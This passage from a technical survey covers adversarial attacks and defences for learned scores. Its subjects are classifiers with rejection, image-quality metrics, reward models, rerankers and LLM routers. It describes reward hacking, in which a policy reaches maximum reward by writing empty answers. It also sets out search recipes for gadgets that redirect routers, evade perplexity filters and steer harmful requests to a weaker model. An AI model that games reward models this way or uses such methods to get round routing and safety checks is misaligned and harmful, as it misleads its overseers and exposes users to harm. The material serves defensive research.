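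They also used the C&W attack to find the smallest change that fools the classifier and gives the image a high score. The figures are the largest change to any pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, averaged over CIFAR-10 images.

| Score | Label fooled | Label and score fooled |
|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet's selector | 14.30 | 30.48 |
| Energy score, computed from the logits | 14.70 | 37.54 |
| Rectified confidence | 14.99 | 38.58 |

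Fooling both the label and the head took a change of 38.58 brightness levels, nearly five times the usual limit of 8. However, the attack counted as successful only if it raised the score above the median for the training images. The rule that rejects 5% of right answers would accept much lower scores, so a real attacker would need a smaller change. The comparison does not show that the head adds protection, because the energy score did almost as well and the top probability was left out.

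### The cost of forced rejection

None of these tests includes an attacker who wants the system to reject correct answers. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, so a person may have to take over. They argue that a classifier should answer when the perturbation is small, and that rejection becomes more acceptable as the perturbation grows.

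Their measure, the total robust loss, assumes that the attacker picks the more damaging of two outcomes for each image. An accepted wrong answer anywhere within the budget ε costs 1. A rejection costs an amount between 0 and 1 that depends on the size r of the change that caused it. They use two kinds of cost:

step cost = 1 if r ≤ α₀ · ε, otherwise 0

ramp cost = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

With α₀ = 0, the defender incurs no penalty for rejecting altered images, but still incurs a penalty of 1 for rejecting an unaltered image. The invented example below has a budget of 8 brightness levels.

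| What the attacker can achieve | Free rejection | Step cost, α₀ = 0.1 | Ramp cost, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rejection with a change of 0.4, no accepted error | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| A rejection with a change of 6, no accepted error | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| An accepted error with a change of 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average loss | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) penalises rejection during training, although Chen and colleagues later said that existing studies typically put no penalty on rejecting altered images. The method trains a classifier and a separate rejection function against attacks on both, and applies a fixed penalty between 0 and 1/2 to every rejection, whatever the size of the change. It did poorly in Pang and colleagues' comparison, with 36.04% accuracy among accepted images at 8/255.

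### Confidence-calibrated training

The drawbacks of rejection matter most for confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which deliberately lowers confidence near each training image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) argued in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that standard adversarial training requires high confidence throughout the perturbation budget and gives the network no sensible behaviour to extrapolate beyond it. CCAT trains the network to become less certain as the perturbation grows, in the hope that it stays uncertain under larger or unfamiliar attacks.

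For an attacked image with a largest pixel change of r, the training target gives the true class a probability of

λ + (1 − λ)/K, where λ = (1 − r/ε)^ρ

and every other class (1 − λ)/K. Beyond the budget λ is 0, so the target is uniform. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target for the true class is 1 on a clean image, 0.41 at a tenth of the budget and 0.10 at half of it. Half of each training batch consists of clean images, which keeps confidence high there. The other half comes from an attack that maximises confidence in any wrong class.

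The resulting classifier rejects even slightly altered images. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues found that CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean digits, and that 75.50% of digits were safe from misclassifications that escaped rejection at an attack budget of 0.4. But an attacker could force a rejection for 99.30% of digits with a change of at most 0.02. This is largely how CCAT trains the network to behave, because with a training budget of 0.3, the target confidence in the true class is already only about 0.55 at a distance of 0.02.

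CCAT was also less robust than earlier tests had suggested. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues first ran the type of PGD attack that Stutz and colleagues had used, which left 43.70% of images safe at 8/255 and 38.20% at 16/255. They then maximised the probability of each wrong class separately and tried several step sizes. These changes reduced the figures to 27.70% and 8.80%, even though the new attack used 200 steps instead of 1,000. CCAT makes confidence nearly flat at some distance from the training images, which may have left the earlier attack with little gradient to follow.

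### Inner and outer attacks

To measure both kinds of damage, Chen and colleagues run two searches on every image. The inner attack looks for a rejected image within the small radius α₀ · ε. The outer attack looks for an accepted wrong answer anywhere within ε. For rectified confidence, the inner attack minimises

log A(z) + log maxⱼ pⱼ(z)

over altered images z, with a smooth approximation of the maximum. The outer attack takes each wrong class j in turn and maximises

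log A(z) + log pⱼ(z)

then keeps the altered image with the highest value. The head is an ordinary differentiable network, so PGD can follow the gradient of the whole expression. Raising the probability of a wrong class also helps to raise the score, because the score is a product that includes the top probability. Both searches used 200 steps, several restarts and three step sizes, and the outer attack also included AutoAttack.

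The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 (lower is better) for networks trained with a budget of 8/255. "Seen" attacks stay within that budget, and "unseen" attacks use 16/255. Each threshold was set to reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images. The first row is calculated from the adversarially trained network's accuracy without rejection. The consistency check in the last row is Chen and colleagues' own defence.

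| Defence | Clean images rejected | Seen, free rejection | Seen, rejection within 0.8/255 costs 1 | Unseen, free rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 0% | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.892 |
| Top probability | 13.0% | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.895 |
| Rectified confidence | 12.1% | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.887 |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Consistency check | 9.6% | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.829 |

Rectified confidence did slightly worse than the top probability under seen attacks and slightly better under unseen ones. Chen and colleagues measured robustness on 1,000 images and trained each network once, so these differences, of 12 and 8 images, are too small to rank the two scores. Rectified confidence also did slightly worse under seen attacks on the other two datasets, with a loss of 0.088 against 0.084 on MNIST and 0.552 against 0.539 on SVHN. Pang and colleagues had measured a gain of 0.9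 points against attacks on the label. That gain did not reappear when the attack also targeted the score, although Chen and colleagues used a smaller network.

Rejection itself lowered the loss under seen attacks by only 0.01 to 0.02 compared with never rejecting, even though both scores rejected more than a tenth of clean images. Attempts to force rejection within a very small radius barely harmed either score. Adversarial training keeps confidence fairly stable under such small changes, whereas with CCAT the attacker could force a rejection or an error on every image.

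Other designs are more vulnerable to forced rejection when the attacker can use the full budget. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) tests a randomised classifier that rejects an image when its repeated predictions disagree. An attack designed to cause this disagreement made it reject 50.8% of CIFAR-10 images.

### Rejecting inconsistent predictions

The consistency check has no learned score. It asks whether the classifier's label would survive a further small attack, and works as follows:

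1. Classify the input x and record the label ŷ.
2. Starting from x, take ten PGD steps that increase the loss for ŷ, staying within a small radius of x. Call the result T(x).
3. Classify T(x). If the label is still ŷ, return it. Otherwise reject x.

For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues set the radius to 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, so that the check rejects about 5% of correct answers on clean images. The defence can use any classifier as its base, and the figures in the table are for standard adversarial training. With TRADES as the base, the losses were 0.429 for seen attacks and 0.781 for unseen ones.

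An image that has only just crossed a class boundary fails the check, because a small step can push it back. To be accepted, it must be at least 1.4/255 past the boundary. Suppose an image is 7/255 from the nearest boundary and the budget is 8/255. The attacker could change its label if there were no check, but an accepted error now requires a change of 8.4/255, which is over the budget. The attacker can still force a rejection with a change of 5.6/255. An image 9/255 from the boundary was safe before the check was added, but a change of 7.6/255 can now make the system reject it.

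Chen and colleagues prove a general version for two classes. If the check finds every label change within its radius of 1.4/255, an accepted error within 8/255 implies that the base classifier already makes an error within 6.6/255. This is because an accepted, misclassified image must still be misclassified after it is moved 1.4/255 back towards the original, or the check would have rejected it. Tramèr had used the same idea, with a radius of half the budget, to turn a robust classifier into a detector.

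This suggests a rough test of the reported results. The base classifier was right on 84.84% of clean images and 47.6% of images attacked at 8/255. A straight line between these values gives about 54% at 6.6/255. The consistency check left 56.7% of images safe when rejection carried no penalty, which is close to that estimate. A much higher figure would have suggested that the attacks were too weak.

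The check is far slower than an added head. Each prediction takes ten forward and backward passes plus two more forward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the check takes about 30 times as much computation as a normal prediction.

The check also turns many errors into rejections, which helps little when rejections are heavily penalised. On MNIST, an adversarially trained TRADES network always classified 89.3% of digits correctly within the budget of 0.3. With the check, an attacker could force a rejection or an error on all but 0.4% of digits. Under a ramp cost with t = 2, the loss was 0.130 with the check and 0.075 with the top probability. But at the unseen budget of 0.4, with no penalty for rejection, the check had a loss of 0.133, while the top probability failed on every digit.

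### How well tested is the check?

Attacking the check requires a gradient through T, which is itself the result of ten PGD steps. Chen and colleagues used BPDA, with the identity function as the substitute for T. Their main outer attack maximises

log pⱼ(z) + log pⱼ(T(z))

for each wrong class j, so that the original and the further altered image get the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10 this left 57.4% of images safe, compared with 57.5% for an attack that simply maximised the wrong class's probability on z. AutoAttack, which ignored the check, left 60.7% safe. For forcing rejections on CIFAR-10, the strongest inner attack was also the simplest one, which only minimised confidence on z.

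Following T therefore added almost nothing on CIFAR-10. This may be because an image that the classifier confidently gets wrong is already hard for the check to change back, or the approximate gradient may be poor. The check always starts from the input and takes the same ten steps, so an attacker could look for misclassified inputs from which those steps fail to reach the nearby boundary. Computing gradients through all ten steps would search for such inputs more directly, but Chen and colleagues did not report such an attack.

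No other group appears to have published an attack on the check. Vashagh and Razavi-Far still listed two-head models and agreement checks among rejection designs in November 2026. Since other defences have failed after passing their designers' own adaptive tests, the loss of 0.433 is best read as a lower limit on the damage an attacker can do.

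## Learned quality scores for images and text

The scores described so far estimate whether a classifier's answer is right. A quality score estimates how good an image or text is, and the selection rule usually picks the candidate with the highest score. An attacker who controls one poor candidate has no label to change or preserve, so they can use the whole perturbation to raise that candidate's score until it ranks first.

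### Scoring a picture without the original

Older image-quality metrics compare a picture with its undistorted original. Adversarial noise usually lowers such a score, because it moves the pixels further from the original. A no-reference metric sees only the picture itself. Its designers ask many people to rate thousands of pictures and average each picture's ratings into a mean opinion score. They then train a network f to predict that average, for example by minimising

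(f(x) − mean opinion score)²

KonIQ-10k, a widely used training set, contains 10,073 photographs rated by online volunteers and workers. Some models depart from the usual training method. RankIQA first learns to compare pairs of artificially distorted pictures, and NIMA predicts the whole distribution of ratings instead of the average.

Researchers judge an image quality metric by how closely its rankings match people's. A close match shows little about how the metric handles images altered to exploit its network.

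Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, give examples of learned quality scores already influencing decisions. The video encoder libaom has a setting that optimises its output for VMAF, a learned video-quality score. In a 2021 comparison of video codecs, the top codecs by VMAF were not the ones viewers rated highest. Microsoft's search engine Bing has used image quality as one factor in ranking pictures. Developers and website owners therefore have a reason to raise the score without improving the picture.

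### Fifteen metrics, nine attacks

Antsiferova and colleagues attacked 15 no-reference metrics from 2017 to 2022. Their attacks lower the loss

J(x) = 1 − f(x) / range

where the range is the difference between the metric's highest and lowest values on the data set. Four of the nine attacks are FGSM and iterative versions of it. Three others compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker can add to any picture. The last two try to make the change less visible, one by concentrating it in textured areas. The other, called MADC, starts from the gradient g₁ of the score and the gradient g₂ of the squared distance from the original, and moves along

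g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / g₂ · g₂) g₂

This removes the part of the step that would change the distance. Most attacks could change each pixel value by up to 10/255, but two of the universal patterns had a limit of 25/255.

The researchers rescaled the scores so that those of unattacked pictures ranged from 0 to 1, which makes an average gain of 0.1 a tenth of the normal range. The table also gives the shift in the distribution of scores under two of the attacks, measured as an energy distance, with a minus sign if the scores fell.

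| Metric | Average gain, all attacks | Shift, ten-step gradient attack | Shift, optimised universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 1.403 | −0.390 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 1.203 | −0.024 |
| RankIQA | 0.184 | 1.063 | 0.295 |
| MetaIQA | 0.241 | 1.307 | 0.183 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.836 | 0.632 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.521 | 1.190 | 0.943 |
| SPAQ | 0.671 | 1.514 | 0.605 |
| FPR | 2.591 | 3.344 | 1.705 |

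Average scores rose for all 15 metrics. The score from FPR, which estimates the features of the missing original, rose by more than 2.5 times its normal range.

MANIQA had the smallest average gain, partly because the universal patterns lowered its score. However, a white-box attacker would choose the attack that works best, and under the ten-step gradient attack MANIQA had the fourth-largest shift of the 15, while CLIP-IQA had the smallest.

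Antsiferova and colleagues noticed that the robust metrics tend to crop or resize the picture first. They also suggest that MetaIQA benefits from a small network and from prior training on many kinds of distortion. But SPAQ also crops its input and did badly, and PaQ-2-PiQ gained twice as much as MetaIQA despite using the same small ResNet-18. Separating these explanations would require changing one feature of a metric at a time.

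The evidence that the attacked pictures looked no better is indirect, because nobody rated them. The researchers measured similarity to the original instead, and every quality metric was easier to fool when the attack could reduce that similarity further. FPR's scores imply that a faint noise pattern made ordinary photographs far better than any in the data set, which is hard to believe. A small gain in score is less conclusive, because an attack could sharpen a picture a little.

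### Defences with and without an informed attacker

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of Image Quality*, tested 25 defences against 14 attacks on seven of these metrics. Most of the defences purify the image before the metric scores it. They tested two settings. In the first, the attacker perturbed the image without knowing about the defence. In the second, the defence was built into the metric, so the attack could use gradients through both.

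The table shows the average change in score, as a percentage of the metric's range, and the rank correlation with human ratings on attacked pictures. A correlation of 1 means the metric orders the pictures exactly as people do.

| Defence | Change, unaware attacker | Change, aware attacker | Correlation, unaware | Correlation, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | – | 0.453 | – |
| Mirror the picture | 9.8% | 88.3% | 0.710 | 0.356 |
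| Resize | 14.1% | 81.1% | 0.598 | 0.241 |
| DISCO, a purification network | 8.6% | 55.3% | 0.677 | 0.505 |
| Add random noise | 16.8% | 55.7% | 0.693 | 0.567 |
| Differentiable JPEG | 11.9% | 32.4% | 0.703 | 0.651 |
| Rotate | 10.7% | 19.2% | 0.582 | 0.502 |
| DiffPure, a diffusion model | 17.5% | 27.6% | 0.549 | 0.466 |
| Ordinary JPEG | 10.6% | not tested | 0.718 | not tested |
| Reduce the number of colours | 28.9% | not tested | 0.645 | not tested |

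Mirroring the picture takes very little computation and misaligns a perturbation designed for the unmirrored version, but an attacker who knows about the mirroring can compute the perturbation for the mirrored picture instead. The 88.3% is higher than the 60.3% without any defence, although mirroring should not make a metric easier to attack. The two settings probably used different mixes of attacks, so the gap between the columns does not exactly measure how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. The results also varied widely between metrics and attacks.

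Resizing did badly against an informed attacker, which makes it a doubtful explanation for why some metrics held up in the 2023 study.

Ordinary JPEG compression has one of the best results against an unaware attacker, but it has no reported result against an aware one. An aware attacker could use BPDA to run ordinary JPEG and take the gradient from the differentiable version, whose change in score rose from 11.9% to 32.4%.

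A more stable score can also be less accurate. DiffPure lowered the correlation on unattacked pictures from 0.748 to 0.566 and took about 2.6 seconds per picture. Gushchin and colleagues note that several of the better defences against an informed attacker use randomness. Expectation over transformation might weaken these defences further.

Adversarial training is harder for quality scores than for class labels because a perturbation that leaves an image's class unchanged may still make it look worse, so that its original rating is too high. Collecting new ratings for every perturbed training image would be impractical, so Gushchin and colleagues lowered the original rating according to a measure of how much the image had changed. They tried this on two metrics with perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The smallest budget gave the best robustness, while larger ones improved the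 ordering of clean images.

The benchmark also includes certified defences based on randomised smoothing. Four of these sort images into quality classes and guarantee that the class stays the same for any change up to a certified Euclidean distance, which averages about 0.19. A 512 by 384 colour image has 589,824 pixel values. Even if these run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.19 spread evenly over them changes each by only about a sixteenth of one brightness level. The guaranteed distance is therefore far too small to cover the benchmark's attacks, although two of the smoothed metrics changed by only about 1% under those attacks, in a test with 10 images per attack.

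General-purpose language models that accept images can also judge quality. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) considers an attacker who perturbs their submitted image within a pixel budget to get the highest possible quality or safety score.

### Reward models and rerankers

A reward model gives a score R(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Its training data are pairs of answers in which people preferred one, y₊, to the other, y₋. The usual loss is

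−ln σ( R(x, y₊) − R(x, y₋) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

If one answer's reward is 2 higher than another's, the predicted probability that it is preferred is 88%. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Developers also use the reward to train the language model itself, in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A router that sends each question to the model with the best predicted answer uses a similar score.

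Search systems often score text in two stages. A retriever turns the query and each passage into vectors and selects the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. A reranker then scores each selected passage together with the query and orders the passages by score. The attacker wants an irrelevant passage to rank first, or a bad answer to rank above a good one.

### Choosing words with a gradient

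PGD can move a pixel from 100 to 101, but there is no word slightly further along from "coffee". Each token (a word or part of a word) enters the network as a vector, its embedding, and most points between embeddings correspond to no token. The gradient can still suggest a replacement. If token a at some position has embedding eₐ, replacing it with token b changes the score s by approximately

(e_b − eₐ) · ∇s

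where the gradient ∇s is taken with respect to the embedding at that position. The attacker computes this for the whole vocabulary and keeps the most promising tokens. The approximation is only reliable for small moves, and changing a token is a large one, so the attacker has to run the model on each shortlisted text to find out whether the score really rises. HotFlip is the best-known attack of this kind. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) uses a two-stage token search to promote a chosen item while keeping the text fluent.

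Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, show how much the restriction to real tokens matters. They attacked process reward models, which score each step of a solution, by adding tokens to flawed solutions of competition mathematics problems. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model called Skywork, a single freely chosen vector was enough to raise the score substantially. With real tokens, they had to add many more to get a large effect on problems that the search had not used:

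| Real tokens added | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.305 |
| 1 | 0.335 |
| 50 | 0.529 |
| 100 | 0.924 |

The same search gained at most 0.07 on a Skywork model with 7 billion parameters and 0.02 on a Qwen model of similar size. Each figure is an average over only eight solutions.

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a language model to maximise the Qwen score, and the outcome suggests that the Qwen result does not reflect robustness. Within 100 training steps, the language model reached the maximum reward of 1.0, while its accuracy fell to zero. It had learned to write one sentence announcing a step-by-step solution and then stop. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and this answer contained none. The token search could only add text to existing solutions, so it could not find this much simpler attack.

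### A language model trained to fool the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to search for such failures deliberately. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that one reward model, the target R₁, scores highly and another, R₂, scores badly. Its training reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T(x), and R₁ − C otherwise

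Here T(x) is the average target score of ordinary answers to the prompt, and C is large enough that the second case is always worse than the first. Suppose λ is 10 and an answer has passed the threshold with R₁ = 1.5. The attacker's reward is then 21.5 if R₂ is −2, but −8.5 if R₂ is 1. The second reward model steers the search away from answers that score well because they are good.

The attack needs only the scores, so keeping the target's weights secret would not prevent it. It succeeds if the target ranks the new answer above an ordinary one but a judge prefers the ordinary one. The table gives success rates with human judges on 50 answers per method.

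| Target | Synonym swaps | Policy trained too long on the target | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron 340B | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

Skywork gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. Attacks on one target transferred weakly or not at all to the others. When another language model judged the answers instead of people, the success rate against Llama-Nemotron was only 24%, perhaps because the answers fooled the judge too. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that reward hacking usually exploits superficial features of normal language, and studies adversarial text that is not normal language.

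Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred and an adversarial answer marked as rejected. After two rounds of attack and retraining, Adv-RM no longer produced successful attacks. Language models trained on the new reward model improved for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

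This defence depends on the two reward models disagreeing. Their disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for adversarial ones. If an answer fools both models, the search has no signal to follow towards it, and the retraining doesn't include it.

### Adversarial training across text scorers

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran a wider set of attacks on a retriever, a reranker and a reward model. One attack makes crude edits, such as swapping characters or deleting words. A second, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose token swaps, and a third takes plausible replacements from a masked language model, which predicts missing words. Each search tests 256 edited texts per step for up to 512 steps, a maximum of 131,072 texts.

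Their defence combines several kinds of adversarial training. For the crude edits and token swaps, it adds the penalty

max(0, s(edited text) − s(original text))²

multiplied by a weight. The penalty requires only that an edit should not raise the score, which avoids the need for a new rating that complicates adversarial training on images. The combination also includes PGD on the token embeddings and examples with irrelevant sentences or queries inserted into the text.

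The next table gives success rates before and after this training. An attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first or a rejected answer outscores the preferred one. Each failed attack counts as 512 edits in the average number of edits.

| Model | Attack | Success before | Success after | Edits before | Edits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Crude edits | 99.7% | 93.5% | 63 | 163 |
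| Retriever | HotFlip | 100% | 100% | 16 | 24 |
| Retriever | Plausible words | 100% | 100% | 34 | 44 |
| Reranker | Crude edits | 94.2% | 80.8% | 122 | 273 |
| Reranker | HotFlip | 97.9% | 94.5% | 62 | 151 |
| Reranker | Plausible words | 93.8% | 92.4% | 88 | 116 |
| Reward model | Crude edits | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Reward model | HotFlip | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Reward model | Plausible words | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

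The training made attacks harder but rarely stopped them. Plausible replacements, which can be made without the weights, still fooled the reward model 97% of the time. The attack in *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, 2026) also promoted passages without access to the weights, and it transferred between different kinds of ranker.

Some of these successes are less serious than they look. Text attacks have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on image changes to keep the meaning intact, and hundreds of edits can rewrite a passage. In one example, the query was whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the irrelevant passage was about trees. By the time the passage ranked first, the plausible-word attack had filled its second half with muddled claims about coffee, so it was still useless but no longer entirely off topic.

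An attack that uses only a small search can make a retriever look more robust than it is. Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever strongly against crude edits, then attacked it with a search that kept 8 candidate texts at a time, tried 8 variants of each and was allowed 128 steps. The attack succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 72% against the untrained retriever. With 16 texts, 16 variants of each and 512 steps, it succeeded 78% of the time against the trained retriever and nearly 100% against the untrained one.

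Training against one kind of attack often failed to help against another. A second attack inserted an unrelated sentence into relevant passages and preferred answers, and succeeded if the score rose at all. It worked on the untrained reranker 21.1% of the time. Training with HotFlip left the rate at 21.8%. Training on insertions cut it to 0.2%, but HotFlip then succeeded every time. The combined training reduced successful insertions from 21.1% to 0.3% for the reranker, from 31.2% to 10.4% for the retriever, and from 2.3% to 0.03% for the reward model.

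Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. HotFlip succeeded 86% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter version of the newer Skywork-Reward-V2, 68% against the 3-billion version and 88% against the 8-billion version. None of the three is known to have had adversarial training.

The robust training did not generally make the scorers worse at their normal work. The retriever and reranker became slightly more effective on average, while the 3-billion-parameter reward model's average fell from 63.3 to 62.9. Tamber and colleagues also used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to train a language model. With the weaker of two limits on how far the language model could drift, a judge preferred its answers to those from ordinary reward training in 46.3% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary training's answers in 42.6%. The gain is small but statistically significant.

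*HARVE* (2026) edits the final-layer weights of a reward model without retraining it. This layer computes the reward as w · h, where h is the network's internal representation of the answer and w is a vector of weights. HARVE compares genuine answers with ones that exploit the reward model, finds the directions in h associated with the exploits, and subtracts the part of w that lies along them. Moving h in those directions then no longer changes the reward. HARVE improved robustness across eight reward models and outperformed fine-tuning. However, an attacker with the edited weights can still search for other directions that raise the reward.

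## Rules that choose a model, an expert or a sensor

Reward models choose among finished answers. A learned score can also determine which model, expert or sensor handles an input, before any answer exists. An attacker can then do damage just by changing that choice, even if every model and expert works normally.

### Routers between language models

A router sends each query x to one of two language models, the stronger of which is more expensive. It computes a score S(x) that estimates how much the query needs the strong model, then chooses that model if S(x) ≥ τ and the weak one otherwise. The operator uses typical queries to set the threshold τ so that a chosen share of them, such as half, goes to the strong model.

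*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasons to attack this rule. A saboteur may want to run up a company's bill. A customer may want to use the strong model for less than it costs to run, which is possible if the company sets its price per query expecting the weak model to answer most queries. Both attackers control only part of the prompt, like any chatbot user. Besides the white-box setting, the paper considers a transfer setting, in which the attacker knows only some other router and has never queried the target.

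Instructing the router to treat a query as complex doesn't work well as a way to get the strong model. Shafran and colleagues tried four such instructions. On one router, all four sent the weak model every school mathematics problem that would otherwise have gone to the strong one.

Their attack puts ten meaningless tokens, which they call a confounder gadget, in front of the query. The search for these tokens works as follows:

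1. Start with ten exclamation marks.
2. Pick one of the ten positions at random and try 32 random tokens there.
3. Keep the version with the highest score S, which may be the current one.
4. Repeat up to 100 times, but stop after 25 rounds without an improvement.

The search needs the router's scores but not its gradients. Shafran and colleagues usually ran it on the gadget without a query, then put the same gadget in front of every query. Adding a query often lowered the score, but the score usually stayed above the threshold.

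They attacked four routers that Ong and colleagues published in 2024. The table gives the percentage of queries originally routed to the weak model that the gadget redirected to the strong one, averaged over ten gadgets.

| Router | How it scores a query | Open-ended questions | Multiple choice | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | From people's preferences between the models' answers to similar queries | 100% | 90% | 98% |
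| Matrix factorisation | By comparing learned vectors for the query and each model | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | With a small text network that predicts which model will do better | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Language-model scorer | With an 8-billion-parameter model that rates difficulty from 1 to 5 | 73% | 95% | 94% |

No query moved from the strong model to the weak one. Ten random tokens, chosen without any search, moved between 6% and 68% of the queries in eleven of the twelve combinations.

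Gadgets found on one router also worked on the others, but the average success rate fell from 94% to 70%. On multiple-choice questions, the rate ranged from 16% to 82% depending on the pair of routers. Gadgets of 50 tokens raised the average success rate on other routers to 84%.

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried the same gadgets on commercial routers whose workings they did not know. On Unify, the gadgets moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's queries to the strong model and multiplied the cost by 1.7. On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 gadgets diverted every query from Llama to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold. NotDiamond already sent 82% of ordinary queries to the strong model, and the gadgets moved only 15% to 21% of the rest.

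### Better answers for the attacker

The gadget helps a customer seeking a discount only if it doesn't make the answers worse. With Llama-3.1-8B as the strong model and a compressed Mixtral as the weak one, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. Shafran and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the models, since the strong one scored 57% on its own and the weak one 33%. But the attacked system did better than the strong model alone, so rerouting can't explain the whole gain.

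The models performed about equally well on the other two kinds of question, and the attack had little effect there. With GPT-4 as the strong model, mathematics accuracy rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. A few answers included a comment on the jumbled characters but still addressed the question.

### Why filtering by perplexity failed

A string of random tokens seems easy to detect because it has high perplexity, meaning that a language model predicts it badly. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity. Shafran and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, which uses little enough compute to run on every query. For one gadget against the similarity router, a perplexity threshold of 55 caught 97% of the altered mathematics questions and flagged 3% of the normal ones.

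They then changed the search to maximise

S(c) − α · |PPL(c) − ρ|

where c is the gadget, PPL its perplexity, ρ the average perplexity of 100 ordinary questions and α = 0.01. The same filter at the same threshold now caught none of the altered questions in that test. Over ten gadgets per router, its average AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.71 on mathematics and close to 0.5 on the other two sets. Aiming for a typical perplexity is safer for the attacker than minimising it, because unusually predictable text would stand out too.

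The constraint reduced the attack's success rate against the similarity router from 90% to 59% on multiple-choice questions and from 98% to 70% on mathematics, but the rate stayed at 100% on open-ended questions. Shafran and colleagues did not tune α, so a better balance may exist.

A stronger language model could check or paraphrase each query, but the cost of that extra call could cancel the savings that justify a router. An operator could also set a separate threshold for each user to keep that user's share of strong-model queries steady, but an attacker could get around this by opening new accounts.

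### RerouteGuard

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attacks the same four router designs with two further aims. One is to send hard questions to the weak model so that users get worse answers. The other is to send it harmful requests, because it refuses fewer of them.

They compared Shafran and colleagues' search with an attack that needs no access to the target router. This attack asks a language model to summarise what difficult (or easy) queries have in common and write a fluent introduction with those features. However, the difficult queries came from proxy routers, and this study used the four target routers as the proxies, so the results may overstate what an outsider could achieve. The table gives the percentage of queries that each attack moved to the attacker's chosen model.

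| Router | Mathematics to strong: search / fluent text | Mathematics to weak: search / fluent text | Harmful requests to weak: search / fluent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | 90% / 79% | 71% / 18% | 45% / 10% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99% / 63% | 95% / 77% | 92% / 63% |
| BERT classifier | 99% / 90% | 74% / 39% | 23% / 14% |
| Language-model scorer | 86% / 41% | 10% / 30% | 9% / 36% |

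Moving queries to the weak model was usually harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any added text, especially rare words, makes a query look more complex, so the router is more likely to choose the strong model. On the matrix factorisation router, where the search worked best, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 43% to 73%.

They also ran a gradient attack, HotFlip, on the language-model scorer. It moved 69% of mathematics questions to the strong model, fewer than the search that used only scores did. The gradient attack optimised its tokens on open-ended questions, and those tokens transferred less well to mathematics.

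Perplexity filtering did nothing against the fluent introductions, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it. The attacks still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time against a majority vote among the four routers.

Zhang and colleagues' own defence is a small network that predicts whether two queries are of the same kind, both normal or both altered. It compares each new query with four normal ones and blocks it if more than half of the comparisons indicate an attack. The network caught nearly all the altered queries from the three attacks it had trained on, even though the test used new triggers. It takes 0.009 seconds per query. Its accuracy on 11,421 genuinely difficult queries was 96%, so it blocked about one in 25 of the queries for which people most need the strong model.

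The guard was tested against attackers who knew about it. The score-based search subtracted half the guard's estimated attack probability from the router's score, and its success rate fell to 0%. The gradient attack added a term for the guard to its loss and succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the guard.

Both tests have weaknesses. The score-based search evaluated the guard on the trigger alone, while the guard in use sees the trigger and the query together. A trigger that passes by itself may not pass in front of a question. The gradient attack's extra term, as printed, is

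−ln( G(t, q) + 10⁻⁸ )

where G is the guard's estimated probability that trigger t with query q is an attack. Minimising this term raises G and makes detection more likely. That may only be a slip in notation, with G standing for the opposite probability here. If the attack really used this loss, though, it was partly working against itself, and a corrected version should succeed more often.

### Learning to defer

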